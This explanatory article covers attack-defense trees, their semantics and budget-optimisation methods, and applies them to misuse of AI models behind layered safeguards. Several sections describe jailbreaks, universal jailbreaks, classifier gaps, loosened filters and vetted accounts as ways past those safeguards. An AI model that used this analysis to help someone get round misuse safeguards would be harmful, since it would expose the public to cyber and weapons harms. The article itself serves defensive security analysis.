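# Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling the Misuse of AI Models Behind Layered Safeguards

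## What is an attack-defense tree, and which safeguards would it have to describe?

An attack-defense tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps, attaches defenses to those steps, and shows how the attacker could counter those defenses. Analysts assign numbers to the steps, most often costs, so that an algorithm can search for the defenses that make an attack as expensive as possible for a given defense budget. The method comes from the security of safes, buildings and computer networks. Companies that sell access to powerful AI models face a similar problem, since some customers may want help with a cyberattack or a weapon and would have to get past several layers of safeguards to obtain it. It is unclear whether attack-defense trees can model this problem well.

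### Attack trees

Attack-defense trees build on attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. That goal is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it will open easily later. Each of these is a smaller goal with branches of its own. For example, a thief who wants the combination can find it written down or get it from the owner, perhaps by bribery. The branches end in basic actions, which the analyst sees no need to break down further.

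Splitting a goal into steps is called refinement, and there are two kinds. Under an OR, the attacker needs only one of the steps, as with the four ways into the safe. Under an AND, the attacker needs all of them. For example, to overhear the combination, a thief must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The tree becomes more useful once each basic action has a number attached, such as its cost. An OR then costs as much as its cheapest step, since a sensible thief will pick that one, and an AND costs the sum of its steps. An analyst can work up from the bottom to find the cost of the cheapest attack on the safe. If the safe holds $100,000 and the thief is after money, the owner can probably ignore every attack that costs more. Schneier noted that the analyst must know the attackers as well as the safe, since organized criminals, unlike most bored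 graduate students, will risk prison.

Schneier also drew up a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. It showed that the length of PGP's encryption keys, the usual worry, hardly mattered, because an attacker could far more easily record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the victim's computer. Schneier compared lengthening the keys to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy would run into it. Anyone who strengthens one layer of protection around an AI model without looking at the ways around it makes the same mistake.

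Defenses hardly appear in these trees. Schneier handled them as "what if" questions. In the article's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If a pay rise for that person raises the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably for thugs to make threats. The diagram doesn't show the pay rise itself; the analyst changes the cost of an attack and recalculates. Schneier had gone a little further in a patent application of December 1996, whose abstract allows node values to represent defenses and lists allocating a security budget as one use of the method.

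### Adding the defender

Representing a defense by changing a number works well enough when the attacker can't respond to the defense, but usually the attacker can. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) uses the history of passwords as an example. People once chose names and ordinary words, so attackers tried every word in a dictionary. System owners then required strong passwords with digits and symbols. Users couldn't remember these, so they wrote them on sticky notes or used the same one everywhere, and attackers looked for the notes or broke into a weaker site where the victim had an account.

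A tree that contains only attacks cannot record a history like that. It is also a poor guide to which defenses to buy, because it leaves out the new attacks that would be needed to overcome each new defense. Kordy and colleagues also asked how an organization can tell whether an expensive measure introduced long ago is still necessary.

They gave defenses nodes of their own, at any level of the tree. Any node, the attacker's or the defender's, may have children of the same side, which refine it by AND or OR. It may also have one child of the opposite side, which counters it. If the opposing side achieves that child's goal, the node above it no longer counts as achieved. The countering node can have its own counter, and so on. The following five-node tree is loosely adapted from one of their examples, which includes a security guard.

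```
Get into the storeroom at night     attacker's goal (OR)
 |-- Force the lock                 attacker's step
 |-- Use a stolen key               attacker's step
 :.. Guard on patrol                defense, counters the goal
      :.. Bribe the guard           attack, counters the guard
```

A thief with a stolen key gets in if there is no guard. A guard on patrol counters the goal at the top of the tree, which blocks both the key and the crowbar. If the thief bribes the guard, the guard no longer blocks either route, but the thief still needs the key or a crowbar to get in.

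A defense's position in the tree matters as much as its type. If the owner had bought a better lock instead of hiring a guard, the lock would be attached to "Force the lock" and would not stop someone from using the stolen key.

In the original data center example, an attacker can bribe the guard, steal the guard's keys, or overpower the guard, which takes superior numbers AND weapons. Remote video cameras counter all three. The guard carries the keys to every room, so hiring a guard protects the building but also creates a new way into it.

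### When the attacker is a customer

Unlike a thief in a storeroom at night, a person who misuses a deployed AI model is normally a customer with an account. Misuse here means using a model that a developer has made available to do harm that the developer prohibits. The attacker does this by typing text, which often looks ordinary. A programmer who maintains a piece of software may ask a model to find security flaws in its source code, and someone who plans to break into computer systems may ask for the same thing in the same words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the AI company Anthropic said that the model would allow this request from everyone, while its safeguards would block other exchanges that could serve good or bad ends. Wherever a developer draws the line between allowed and blocked requests, honest people will make requests on both sides of it.

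Misuse has become more dangerous as models have become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its model Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In the same month, Anthropic judged that its underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

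A customer whose request is refused can reword it and try again. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. The most dangerous kind is the universal jailbreak, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. Someone who has one doesn't need to search for a new jailbreak for each question.

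Clymer and colleagues deliberately consider only a "novice" attacker, who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a misuse attempt only when such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They then measure safeguards by evasion cost, the time someone must spend getting past them to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Evasion cost seems suited to an attack tree, but their definition of an attacker excludes governments and well-funded criminal groups, and a safeguard that discourages a lone amateur may barely hinder a team.

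### The safeguards

Clymer and colleagues studied a hypothetical developer with safeguards that they expected leading AI companies to use. The table lists what each safeguard acts on.

| Safeguard | Acts on | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model | Trains the model to follow written principles that prohibit help with large-scale harm |
| Input classifier | Each request | Runs a separate model that rejects harmful requests before they reach the main one, and logs them |
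| Output classifier | The request and the answer together | Runs a second check that blocks harmful answers, and logs them |
| Identity checks | The person who opens an account | Makes a new account hard to get after a ban, and an attempt to get one suspicious |
| Suspensions, bans and reports | The account, then the person | Suspends, warns and finally bans users who keep sending suspicious requests; has a human review the worst cases and report them to the authorities |
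| Jailbreak bounty | The supply of jailbreaks | Pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls within a novice's reach |
| Rapid patching | The next version of the model and classifiers | Adds known jailbreaks to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours |

Developers' practice in 2026 broadly resembles this list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, uses the term "defense in depth" and describes combining safeguards that block with monitoring. The details differ in ways that matter when drawing a tree.

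Refusal training and classifiers can fail separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, received versions of a single OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. An early version without biological classifiers rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the weakness. But a user who got past the classifiers would have met very little further resistance, at least on this test. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), notes that OpenAI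 adjusted the refusal boundaries of its new models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

A classifier can redirect a flagged query instead of blocking it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the queries that the safeguards caught, so an attacker still gets a reply, but a less capable one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they also catch harmless requests, and reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions.

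Developers adjust classifiers when false alarms annoy customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. An analyst therefore can't give a classifier one fixed strength on a diagram. A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, rather than members of the public.

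Of the safeguards in the table, identity checks now differ most from their description there. Clymer and colleagues want them mainly to keep banned users from returning, but Anthropic also uses vetting to decide which safeguards apply to a customer. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), as of November anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification program. Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in these domains. This arrangement restricts legitimate researchers less than one strict filter for everyone would, but it also makes a vetted account worth stealing, like the guard's keys.

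Actual practice on bans closely matches what the table describes. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether that is many or few.

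A bounty takes cheap jailbreaks off the market and gives them to the people who write the patches, so it strengthens filters only indirectly. Clymer and colleagues expect this work to continue for as long as the model is on sale, because safeguards can lose effectiveness as more adversaries try to get past them. Fable 5 needed such a repair within about three weeks of its launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That is a good figure, but it measures performance against one known technique, not against new ones.

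In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop quoted the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The classic analysis of an attack-defense tree makes two assumptions that don't hold for AI safeguards. It assumes that an action always succeeds once someone carries it out, and that the tree stays as the analyst drew it. AI safeguards sometimes fail, since a classifier that stops one wording of a request may let another through. Attackers also learn from refusals, and developers retrain, loosen and tighten their filters, so the tree changes while people are still using it.

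## How does a tree decide whether an attack succeeds?

Whether an attack succeeds depends on which basic actions the two sides carry out. The analyst marks each action as done or not done, then works up the tree, as Schneier did with costs, to determine whether the root is achieved. The analyst can do this by hand for a small tree, provided that the tree follows a few rules about which nodes can go where.

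### Writing a tree down

Every node belongs to one of two players. The proponent is the player whose goal is at the root, and the other is the opponent. The proponent is usually the attacker, but the same rules apply when it is the defender, as in Kordy and colleagues' data center example, where the root goal is to keep customers' data confidential.

Each node can have only one counter, so if a goal has several possible counters, the analyst groups them under a single OR. Kordy and colleagues chose this limit to keep trees close to a description in ordinary language. They noted that allowing several counters per node would not make the trees more expressive.

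Large trees are hard to draw, so in *How well can I secure my system?* Kordy and Wideł also write them as terms, which fit on a line or two. In the grammar below, A stands for any tree whose root is an attacker's goal, D for any tree whose root is a defender's goal, and lowercase letters for basic actions. C means "countered by".

```
A  =  a  or  OR(A, ..., A)  or  AND(A, ..., A)  or  C(A, D)
D  =  d  or  OR(D, ..., D)  or  AND(D, ..., D)  or  C(D, A)
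```

The tree for the storeroom burglary becomes C(OR(force, key), C(guard, bribe)). The grammar doesn't allow an AND or an OR to mix the two players' steps, so only a C can combine one player's steps with the other's.

The term omits the names of the larger goals, such as "Get into the storeroom at night", so they have no effect on the calculation. People can overlook this. Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, give the example of a student who wants access to a teacher's laptop. An analyst might refine that goal into getting the username and getting the password, but then the tree has no step for logging in. Bossuat and Kordy recommend hiding the names of all refined goals and checking whether the remaining steps would be enough.

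The notation also has only one kind of defense. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, compares attack-defense trees with the similar "attack countermeasure trees". In the latter, the analyst can't break a defense into steps or show the attacker countering it, but can distinguish detecting an attack from mitigating it. In an attack-defense tree, a classifier that blocks a request and one that only logs it would look the same.

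### The structure function

The structure function takes both players' choices and gives each node the value 1 (achieved) or 0 (not achieved). Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, define it case by case:

| Node | It has the value 1 when |
|---|---|
| Basic action | its owner carries it out |
| AND | all its children have the value 1 |
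| OR | at least one of its children has the value 1 |
| C(x, y) | x has the value 1 and y has the value 0 |

In symbols, the value of C(x, y) is x ∧ ¬y, or "x and not y". These rules apply to both players' nodes, so a defense with the value 1 works. If the root belongs to the attacker and has the value 1, the attack succeeds.

In Kordy and Wideł's example, an attacker, Eve, wants the password to Bob's Windows account. She can guess it, or steal the file where the computer stores scrambled passwords and run a cracking program on it. Bob can encrypt his disk with either a password or a key file on a separate disk, and Eve has a counterattack against each method.

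```
Get Bob's Windows password               Eve (OR)
 |-- Hack the computer                   Eve (AND)
 |    |-- Steal the password file        Eve
 |    |    :.. Encrypt the disk          Bob (OR)
 |    |         |-- With a password      Bob
 |    |         |    :.. Eavesdrop       Eve
 |    |         |         :.. Training   Bob
 |    |         |-- With a key file      Bob
 |    |              :.. Steal key disk  Eve
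 |    |-- Run the cracker                Eve
 |         :.. Very strong password      Bob
 |-- Guess the password                  Eve
```

Suppose Bob encrypts the disk with a password and does nothing else, while Eve steals the file, runs the cracker and eavesdrops as Bob types. Bob has had no security training, so the eavesdropping has the value 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1. It counters the disk password, which gets 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0. Bob has no key file, so both branches of the encryption are 0, which makes the encryption 0. It therefore fails to stop Eve from stealing the file or running the cracker, and both actions get 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1. The AND above them is then 1 and so is the root, which means Eve gets the password.

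The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Bob's defense set | Eve's actions | Encryption | Steal file | Run cracker | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | File, cracker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disk password | File, cracker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disk password | File, cracker, eavesdrop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disk password, training | File, cracker, eavesdrop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disk password, key file | File, cracker, eavesdrop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
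| Disk password, key file | File, cracker, eavesdrop, key disk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four defenses | Guess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bob gains from using both a disk password and a key file because they are under an OR that belongs to him, so Eve has to defeat both. If they were under an AND, Eve would need to defeat only one. In general, one player's OR works like an AND for the other.

The last row is correct for the tree as drawn, although it looks wrong that Eve gets in by guessing when Bob has chosen a very strong password. Kordy and Wideł attach the strong password as a counter only to the cracker, and they assume that every action a player carries out succeeds. A single missing counter is therefore enough to make every defense useless.

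### Extra actions never hurt the player who takes them

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that an additional attack action can never turn a successful attack into a failed one, and that an additional defense can never help the attacker. Their proof requires that no basic action belong to both the attacker and the defender.

These yes-or-no calculations are therefore no harder for attack-defense trees than for ordinary attack trees. For example, the storeroom tree's formula is (force ∨ key) ∧ ¬(guard ∧ ¬bribe), where ∨ means "or", and it can be rewritten as (force ∨ key) ∧ (no guard ∨ bribe). If the analyst treats "no guard" as one more thing that helps the thief, this is an attack tree of ANDs and ORs with no negations, so any algorithm for attack trees will work. The result also covers scales with more than two values, such as "fully",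 "partly" and "not" feasible, as long as negation on those scales allows the same rewriting. "Partly" is a grade here, not a probability.

An attacker who does everything always succeeds against a defender who does nothing, so checking whether some combination of choices lets the attacker succeed takes constant time. A more useful question is whether the attacker can succeed against every defense set. Since extra actions never hurt the player who takes them, the analyst can answer this by letting both players do everything and evaluating the tree once. In the earlier examples, the thief gets into the storeroom because the bribe cancels the guard. Eve gets Bob's password, but only by guessing; if guessing were impossible, Bob would win. Real players can't do everything, so finding the best affordable defenses requires assigning costs to actions.

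The same result means that an attack-defense tree can't directly represent a defense that makes a system less safe. For example, hiring a guard who carries the keys to every room might make a data center less safe if the keys are easy to steal. In the tree, when a thief steals the keys, the value of the guard falls to 0, as if the owner had hired nobody, and it can't fall any further. An analyst could get around this by adding "employ nobody with keys" as a separate defense that counters the theft, but nothing in the tree would then stop the owner from choosing both that defense and the guard. A vetted account with looser safeguards raises the same difficulty.

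### What alternation means

Alternation is the nesting of one player's counter under the other's. In Bob's tree, training counters eavesdropping, which counters the disk password, which counters the theft of the file. The structure function takes all the choices at once, so the nesting does not represent a sequence of moves, even though Kordy and colleagues introduced the method with a history of passwords in which each side responded to the other. The function gives the same result whether Bob took the training years ago or signed up after noticing Eve in the room, although in the second case Eve may already know the disk password.

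Nesting doesn't record how often anyone acts, either. An action is done or not done, so a customer gets a 1 for that step whether they send one reworded request or five hundred. Kordy and colleagues mentioned infinite trees as a possible way to study automated attacks and defenses that keep evolving, but considered only finite ones.

Nesting records which action cancels which, and it is easy to get wrong. Bossuat and Kordy describe a tree in which a student can find a teacher's password on a sticky note. In the tree, security training counters this, and tricking the teacher into revealing the password counters the training. Under the structure function, a student who tricks the teacher but never looks for a note gets nothing, even though the teacher has revealed the password. The trick belongs next to the sticky note, under the OR, because it is another way to get the password and doesn't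 undo the training. Bossuat and Kordy's test for a counter is whether achieving it disables the goal directly above it.

### The equivalence with games

An attack–defense tree has no turns, but analysts can translate it into a game in which two players alternate moves until one wins and the other loses. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that the translation works in both directions.

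If the attacker owns the root, the translation works as follows:

- An attacker's OR becomes a choice for the attacker, who picks the branch to pursue.
- An attacker's AND becomes a choice for the defender. The attacker needs every branch, so the defender picks the one most likely to fail.
- A counter to an attacker's goal becomes a choice for the defender, who either uses the counter or lets the attacker try for the goal.
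- A basic action becomes a choice for its owner between a winning and a losing end, which correspond to doing it and not doing it.

The defender's nodes follow the same rules with the roles reversed. The translation inserts a dummy move with only one option wherever the same player would otherwise move twice in a row. The attacker has a winning strategy in the game exactly when some set of attack actions succeeds against every defense set. The parts of the tree also correspond to parts of the game, so an analyst can see where a player wins.

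This lets analysts borrow methods from game theory, which is much older and better developed. The game doesn't represent timing, because the order of moves comes from the shape of the tree, not the order of events. The equivalence also covers only winning and losing. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues left costs to future work, along with outcomes in which both sides gain (the attacker buys the goal from the defender) or both lose (the attack fails but does damage). They also left out games in which a player lacks information, which matters for AI models because a customer whose request fails may not know which safeguard stopped it.

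### Why one tree can have several meanings

Analysts often want to know more than whether an attack is possible, and the answer can then depend on how they interpret the tree. Kordy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. One analyst writes AND(OpenDoor, OpenDoor, OpenDoor), and another writes OpenDoor. Both trees give the same answer about whether the attacker can get through, because someone who can open one door can open all three. But they give different answers about how long the attack takes. At an illustrative one minute per door, the first tree gives three minutes and the second gives one.

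A semantics is a rule for deciding when two trees represent the same scenario. The propositional semantics treats each tree as a logical formula, as the structure function does. "Open and open and open" is logically the same as "open", so the trees for the three doors are equivalent.

The multiset semantics lists the ways to achieve the root goal. A multiset is a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Each way is a bundle with two parts: the actions the proponent must carry out, and the actions the opponent must not carry out. The storeroom tree has four bundles:

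| The thief must | The owner must not |
|---|---|
| Force the lock | Hire a guard |
| Use the stolen key | Hire a guard |
| Force the lock, bribe the guard | – |
| Use the stolen key, bribe the guard | – |

The owner can't prevent the attacks in the last two rows. For the doors, under the multiset semantics, the longer tree has one bundle with three openings and the shorter tree has one bundle with one opening, so the two trees are no longer equivalent.

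Mixing up these interpretations produces wrong numbers. In another of Kordy and colleagues' examples, an attack requires two actions that cost 5 and 7, plus a third that costs 6 to overcome a defense, for a total of 18. Writing the first action twice leaves the formula logically unchanged but raises the total to 23. Adding up costs is therefore incompatible with the propositional semantics but compatible with the multiset semantics, under which the two trees represent different attacks.

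### Repeated actions

A repeated label in a tree can mean two things. Bossuat and Kordy call repeated nodes clones if they represent a single act, so that doing it once is enough, and twins if the attacker has to perform the same kind of act separately for each node. The propositional semantics treats all repeats as clones and the multiset semantics treats them all as twins, so neither is right for every tree.

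Their example of a student who steals an exam contains both. The student needs the exam questions and the solutions, which are on the same laptop. Getting access to the laptop takes 45 minutes and appears twice in the tree, once for each file, but the student needs to do it only once. Copying to a USB stick also appears twice, and the student has to do that for each file. Counting every node gives a minimum of 210 minutes for the whole attack, but counting access to the laptop only once reduces this to 165.

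Bossuat and Kordy solve this by adding an index to each label. Clones share an index, and twins have different ones. The set semantics still lists the ways to achieve the goal, but as ordinary sets, in which each indexed action appears only once.

The error can also lead the defender to prioritise the wrong attack. In *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, Kordy and Wideł (2018) describe a thief who wants money from a bank account, with invented costs. The cheapest cash-machine attack that the victim can't block costs 165: 75 for a hidden camera, 20 for eavesdropping, 60 for stealing the card and 10 for withdrawing the cash. The thief could also use online banking, which requires a username and a password. One fake website collects both for 70, stealing the phone that receives the security codes costs 60, and making the transfer costs 10, so the online attack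 costs 140 and is the cheapest of all. Counting the website twice, once for the username and once for the password, raises the total to 210 and makes the cash machine look like the weak point.

A universal jailbreak is a clone in this sense. If an attacker needs a model's help with ten steps of a plan, a tree that adds the cost of a new jailbreak at each step will greatly overstate the cost of the attack.

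Working up from the bottom takes time proportional to the size of the tree, while listing every possible attack can take exponentially longer. Kordy and Wideł offer an algorithm between the two, whose worst-case running time doubles with each additional cloned action but otherwise grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. They also show that the bottom-up method gives the right answer if no label repeats, or if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. For example, an attack requires as much skill as its most difficult step, and repeating that step doesn't require any more.

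Another solution is to draw a cloned action once and connect it to every goal that needs it. The diagram then becomes a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have several parents but no path leads back to its start. Kordy and colleagues avoided such graphs in 2012 because shared nodes allow several interpretations and complicate the semantics. Copae and colleagues allow them from the start, and their structure function works on them unchanged. But *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) points out that sharing a node makes no difference under the multiset semantics. An analyst who merges two nodes but still uses multisets will therefore count the action twice.

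### Putting steps in order

An ordinary AND requires all its steps, in any order. In many attacks the order matters, as when a thief must enter a building before opening the safe. A sequential AND, or SAND, requires the steps to happen in order from left to right. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that an attack is then more than a set of actions, so the analyst must also record which actions come before which.

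*Semantics of Attack-Defense Trees for Dynamic Countermeasures* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2023) combines sequences with counters. It describes an attack as a trace, a series of snapshots of the system, and a tree as the set of all traces that achieve its goal. An OR accepts a trace if any of its branches does. A SAND joins a trace of the first step to a trace of the second. A counter accepts traces that achieve the attacker's goal but not the defender's.

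In Brihaye and colleagues' main example, a thief must enter a building and then reach a point when two safes are open, with no guard present at any time in between. A guard who left before the thief arrived doesn't matter. The example then adds a disguise, which counters the guard only while the thief wears it. The structure function can't express either condition because it doesn't represent whether one event happens before or during another.

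Brihaye and colleagues also showed that the sets of traces such trees can describe are exactly the star-free languages. These are sets of sequences that one can define with "and", "or", "not" and "followed by", but without an instruction to repeat something any number of times. For example, a SAND of three flagged requests can represent a rule that bans an account after the third one. A tree can even describe two events that strictly alternate for as long as they like, although this takes a counter nested under another counter. It can't describe an even number of attempts, but few security rules depend on that. They also proved that when trees take time into account, each further level of nesting lets them describe sets of traces that shallower trees can't.

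The added power makes some calculations much harder. Checking whether a given trace, such as a log file, matches a tree is still efficient. Checking whether any successful attack exists took constant time under the propositional semantics, but with traces it is NP-complete even for trees with at most one level of counters, so probably no method is fast in every case. One reason is that a leaf is now a condition on the system, and conditions can contradict each other. For deeper trees, each level adds another exponential to the known upper bounds, and if the depth is unlimited, no fixed number of exponentials is enough.

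## How is the best affordable set of defenses found?

Extra defenses never help the attacker, so a defender with unlimited money would buy them all. On a limited budget, the defender has to choose which set to buy. Ten defenses make 1,024 possible sets and twenty make more than a million, and the analyst has to work out the attacker's cheapest way in for each one. In 2017, Kordy and Wideł published a method that finds the best set of defenses for a given budget. In 2025, Copae and colleagues published one that does this for every budget at once.

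### Matching attacks to defenses

Kordy and Wideł start by listing the attack strategies. An attack strategy is a set of actions that achieves the root goal against at least one defense set and includes no unnecessary actions. In the tree for Bob's Windows password, Eve has five. She can guess the password, or steal the password file and run the cracker. The other three combine the theft and the cracker with eavesdropping, stealing the key disk, or both, in case Bob has encrypted his disk. Running the cracker and also guessing isn't a strategy, because guessing alone would be enough.

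For each attack strategy, the analyst then needs the minimal defense sets that stop it. A defense set is minimal if removing any one of its actions would let the attack succeed. Kordy and Wideł call the full list of pairs of attack strategies and defense sets the defense semantics. They needed a new semantics because the older ones represent only one player's point of view. Suppose a burglary fails only if the owner both locks the door and sets the alarm. The multiset semantics lists two ways for the burglar to succeed, one that requires an unlocked door and one that requires the alarm to be off. It doesn't list the owner's defense, which is to lock the door and set the alarm.

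The algorithm finds the pairs by following the counters down from the root. Take Eve's longest strategy, in which she steals the file, runs the cracker, eavesdrops and steals the key disk. A disk password would protect the file, but the eavesdropping defeats it, so the algorithm looks for a defense against eavesdropping and finds the security training. Nothing in Eve's strategy defeats the training, so the disk password and the training together are one answer. The key file leads nowhere, because Eve has the key disk and Bob has no defense against its theft. A very strong password stops the cracker by itself. The whole defense semantics has ten pairs:

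| Eve's strategy | Minimal defense sets that stop it |
|---|---|
| File, cracker | Strong password; or disk password; or key file |
| File, cracker, eavesdrop | Strong password; or key file; or disk password and training |
| File, cracker, key disk | Strong password; or disk password |
| File, cracker, eavesdrop, key disk | Strong password; or disk password and training |

The table omits guessing because no defense in the tree stops it. Wideł (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, stresses that the defense semantics leaves out attacks with no possible defense. The results are therefore easy to misread.

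### The integer program

Kordy and Wideł turn the list of pairs into an integer linear program. This is a standard kind of optimization problem in which the variables are whole numbers, and the goal and the constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by constants. Here every variable is 0 or 1:

- x_k is 1 if the defender carries out basic action k.
- f_j is 1 if at least one action is missing from defense set D_j.
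- z_i is 1 if attack strategy A_i still works.

The tree supplies the constants. P_ij is 1 if the defense semantics pairs A_i with D_j, and y_kj is 1 if action k belongs to D_j. There are p defense actions in total, and the budget is B. To stop as many attack strategies as possible, the program is:

```
minimize     z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_n

subject to   Σ_k cost_k · x_k  ≤  B

             f_j  ≥  Σ_k y_kj · (1 − x_k) / p        for every j
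             f_j  ≤  Σ_k y_kj · (1 − x_k)            for every j

             z_i  ≥  1 + Σ_j P_ij · (f_j − 1)        for every i
             z_i  ≤  Σ_j P_ij · f_j / Σ_j P_ij       for every i

             every x_k, f_j and z_i is 0 or 1
```

The first constraint keeps spending within the budget. The sum in the next two constraints counts the actions of D_j that the defender leaves out. If the count is zero, the upper limit forces f_j to be 0. If it is more than zero, the lower limit is positive, so f_j must be 1. The last two constraints set z_i for each attack A_i. If every defense set that could stop A_i is incomplete, z_i must be 1. If at least one is complete, the upper limit falls below 1, so z_i must be 0.

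In Kordy and Wideł's example, Bob has a budget of 50 minutes to learn about security. Learning to choose a password that resists the cracker would take 60 minutes, the disk password 20, the key file 30 and the training 25. The program selects the disk password and the training, which together take 45 minutes and stop all four strategies in the table. If the training took 45 minutes instead of 25, that combination would take 65 minutes and exceed his budget. The best choice would then be the disk password and the key file, which stop three of the four.

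Eve can still guess the password in both cases. The program gives Bob a perfect score because it counts only attacks that some defense could stop.

The same constraints work with other goals. Kordy and Wideł show how to minimize the worst damage that any remaining attack could do, and how to maximize the cost of the cheapest remaining attack. For the latter, they add a variable C, tell the program to maximize it, and limit it for every attack strategy:

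```
C  ≤  z_i · Cost(A_i)  +  (1 − z_i) · Σ_q Cost(A_q)
```

If A_i still works, C can't exceed its cost. If the defender has stopped A_i, the limit rises to the combined cost of all the strategies, so A_i no longer restricts C. Wideł later replaced that combined cost with twice the cost of the most expensive strategy. A result above the highest single cost then means that the defender has stopped every strategy on the list. With the original formula and only one strategy on the list, the result would be the same whether the defender had stopped it or not.

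Neither formula includes the attacks that dropped out. If Eve could guess the password for almost nothing, the program would still return a high value for C. An analyst should therefore use the lower of that value and the cost of the cheapest attack that no defense can stop.

### Shape matters more than size

Kordy and Wideł tested their program on randomly generated trees, using a free solver on an ordinary laptop processor. They set the budget at half the total cost of all the defenses.

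| Nodes | Attack strategies | Pairs | Time to list strategies | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8,191 | 53,248 | 129 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 3,955 | 57,508 | 0.02 seconds | 0.58 seconds |
| 80 | 3 | 99 | over 3 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| 100 | 25 | 32 | under 0.01 seconds | over 1 hour |
| 500 | 23 | 71 | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

The largest tree was among the easiest, so an analyst can't tell from the size of a tree how long the program will take. The listing was slow for one of the 80-node trees because of how the algorithm handles a defender's OR. Bob may want several of the options under an OR, as with the disk password and the key file, so the algorithm goes through every subset of them, and each further option doubles the number of subsets. The solver can also be slow on a small problem, as it was for the 100-node tree.

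### Different goals, different defenses

The choice of goal can completely change which defenses are recommended. In *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*, Fila and Wideł studied an engineering student who wants to reprogram their home electricity meter to lower the bill. The tree has 68 nodes and 33 attacks, and Fila and Wideł adapted the integer program to allow repeated actions.

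An electricity company with €20,000 to spend can stop the most attacks, 29 of the 33, by requiring authentication for changes to the meter's settings and checking the backgrounds of new employees. But two of the remaining four attacks cost the student nothing, since they only involve finding a suitable technician and coercing that person into changing the meter. If the company instead wants to raise the cost of the cheapest attack, it should spend the same budget on background checks and on keeping information about its staff off the internet and out of the trash. All the free attacks then fail, and the student has to spend at least €14, the price of the parts for a homemade probe that connects to the meter.

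With a budget of €30,000, the program for the second goal adds a scheme to warn staff about social engineering. This raises the company's spending from €19,520 to €21,020, but the cheapest attack still costs €14. The program allows the extra spending because it only requires the total to stay within the budget. With a budget of €40,000, both goals lead to the same defenses, which cost €33,120 and stop every attack in the tree.

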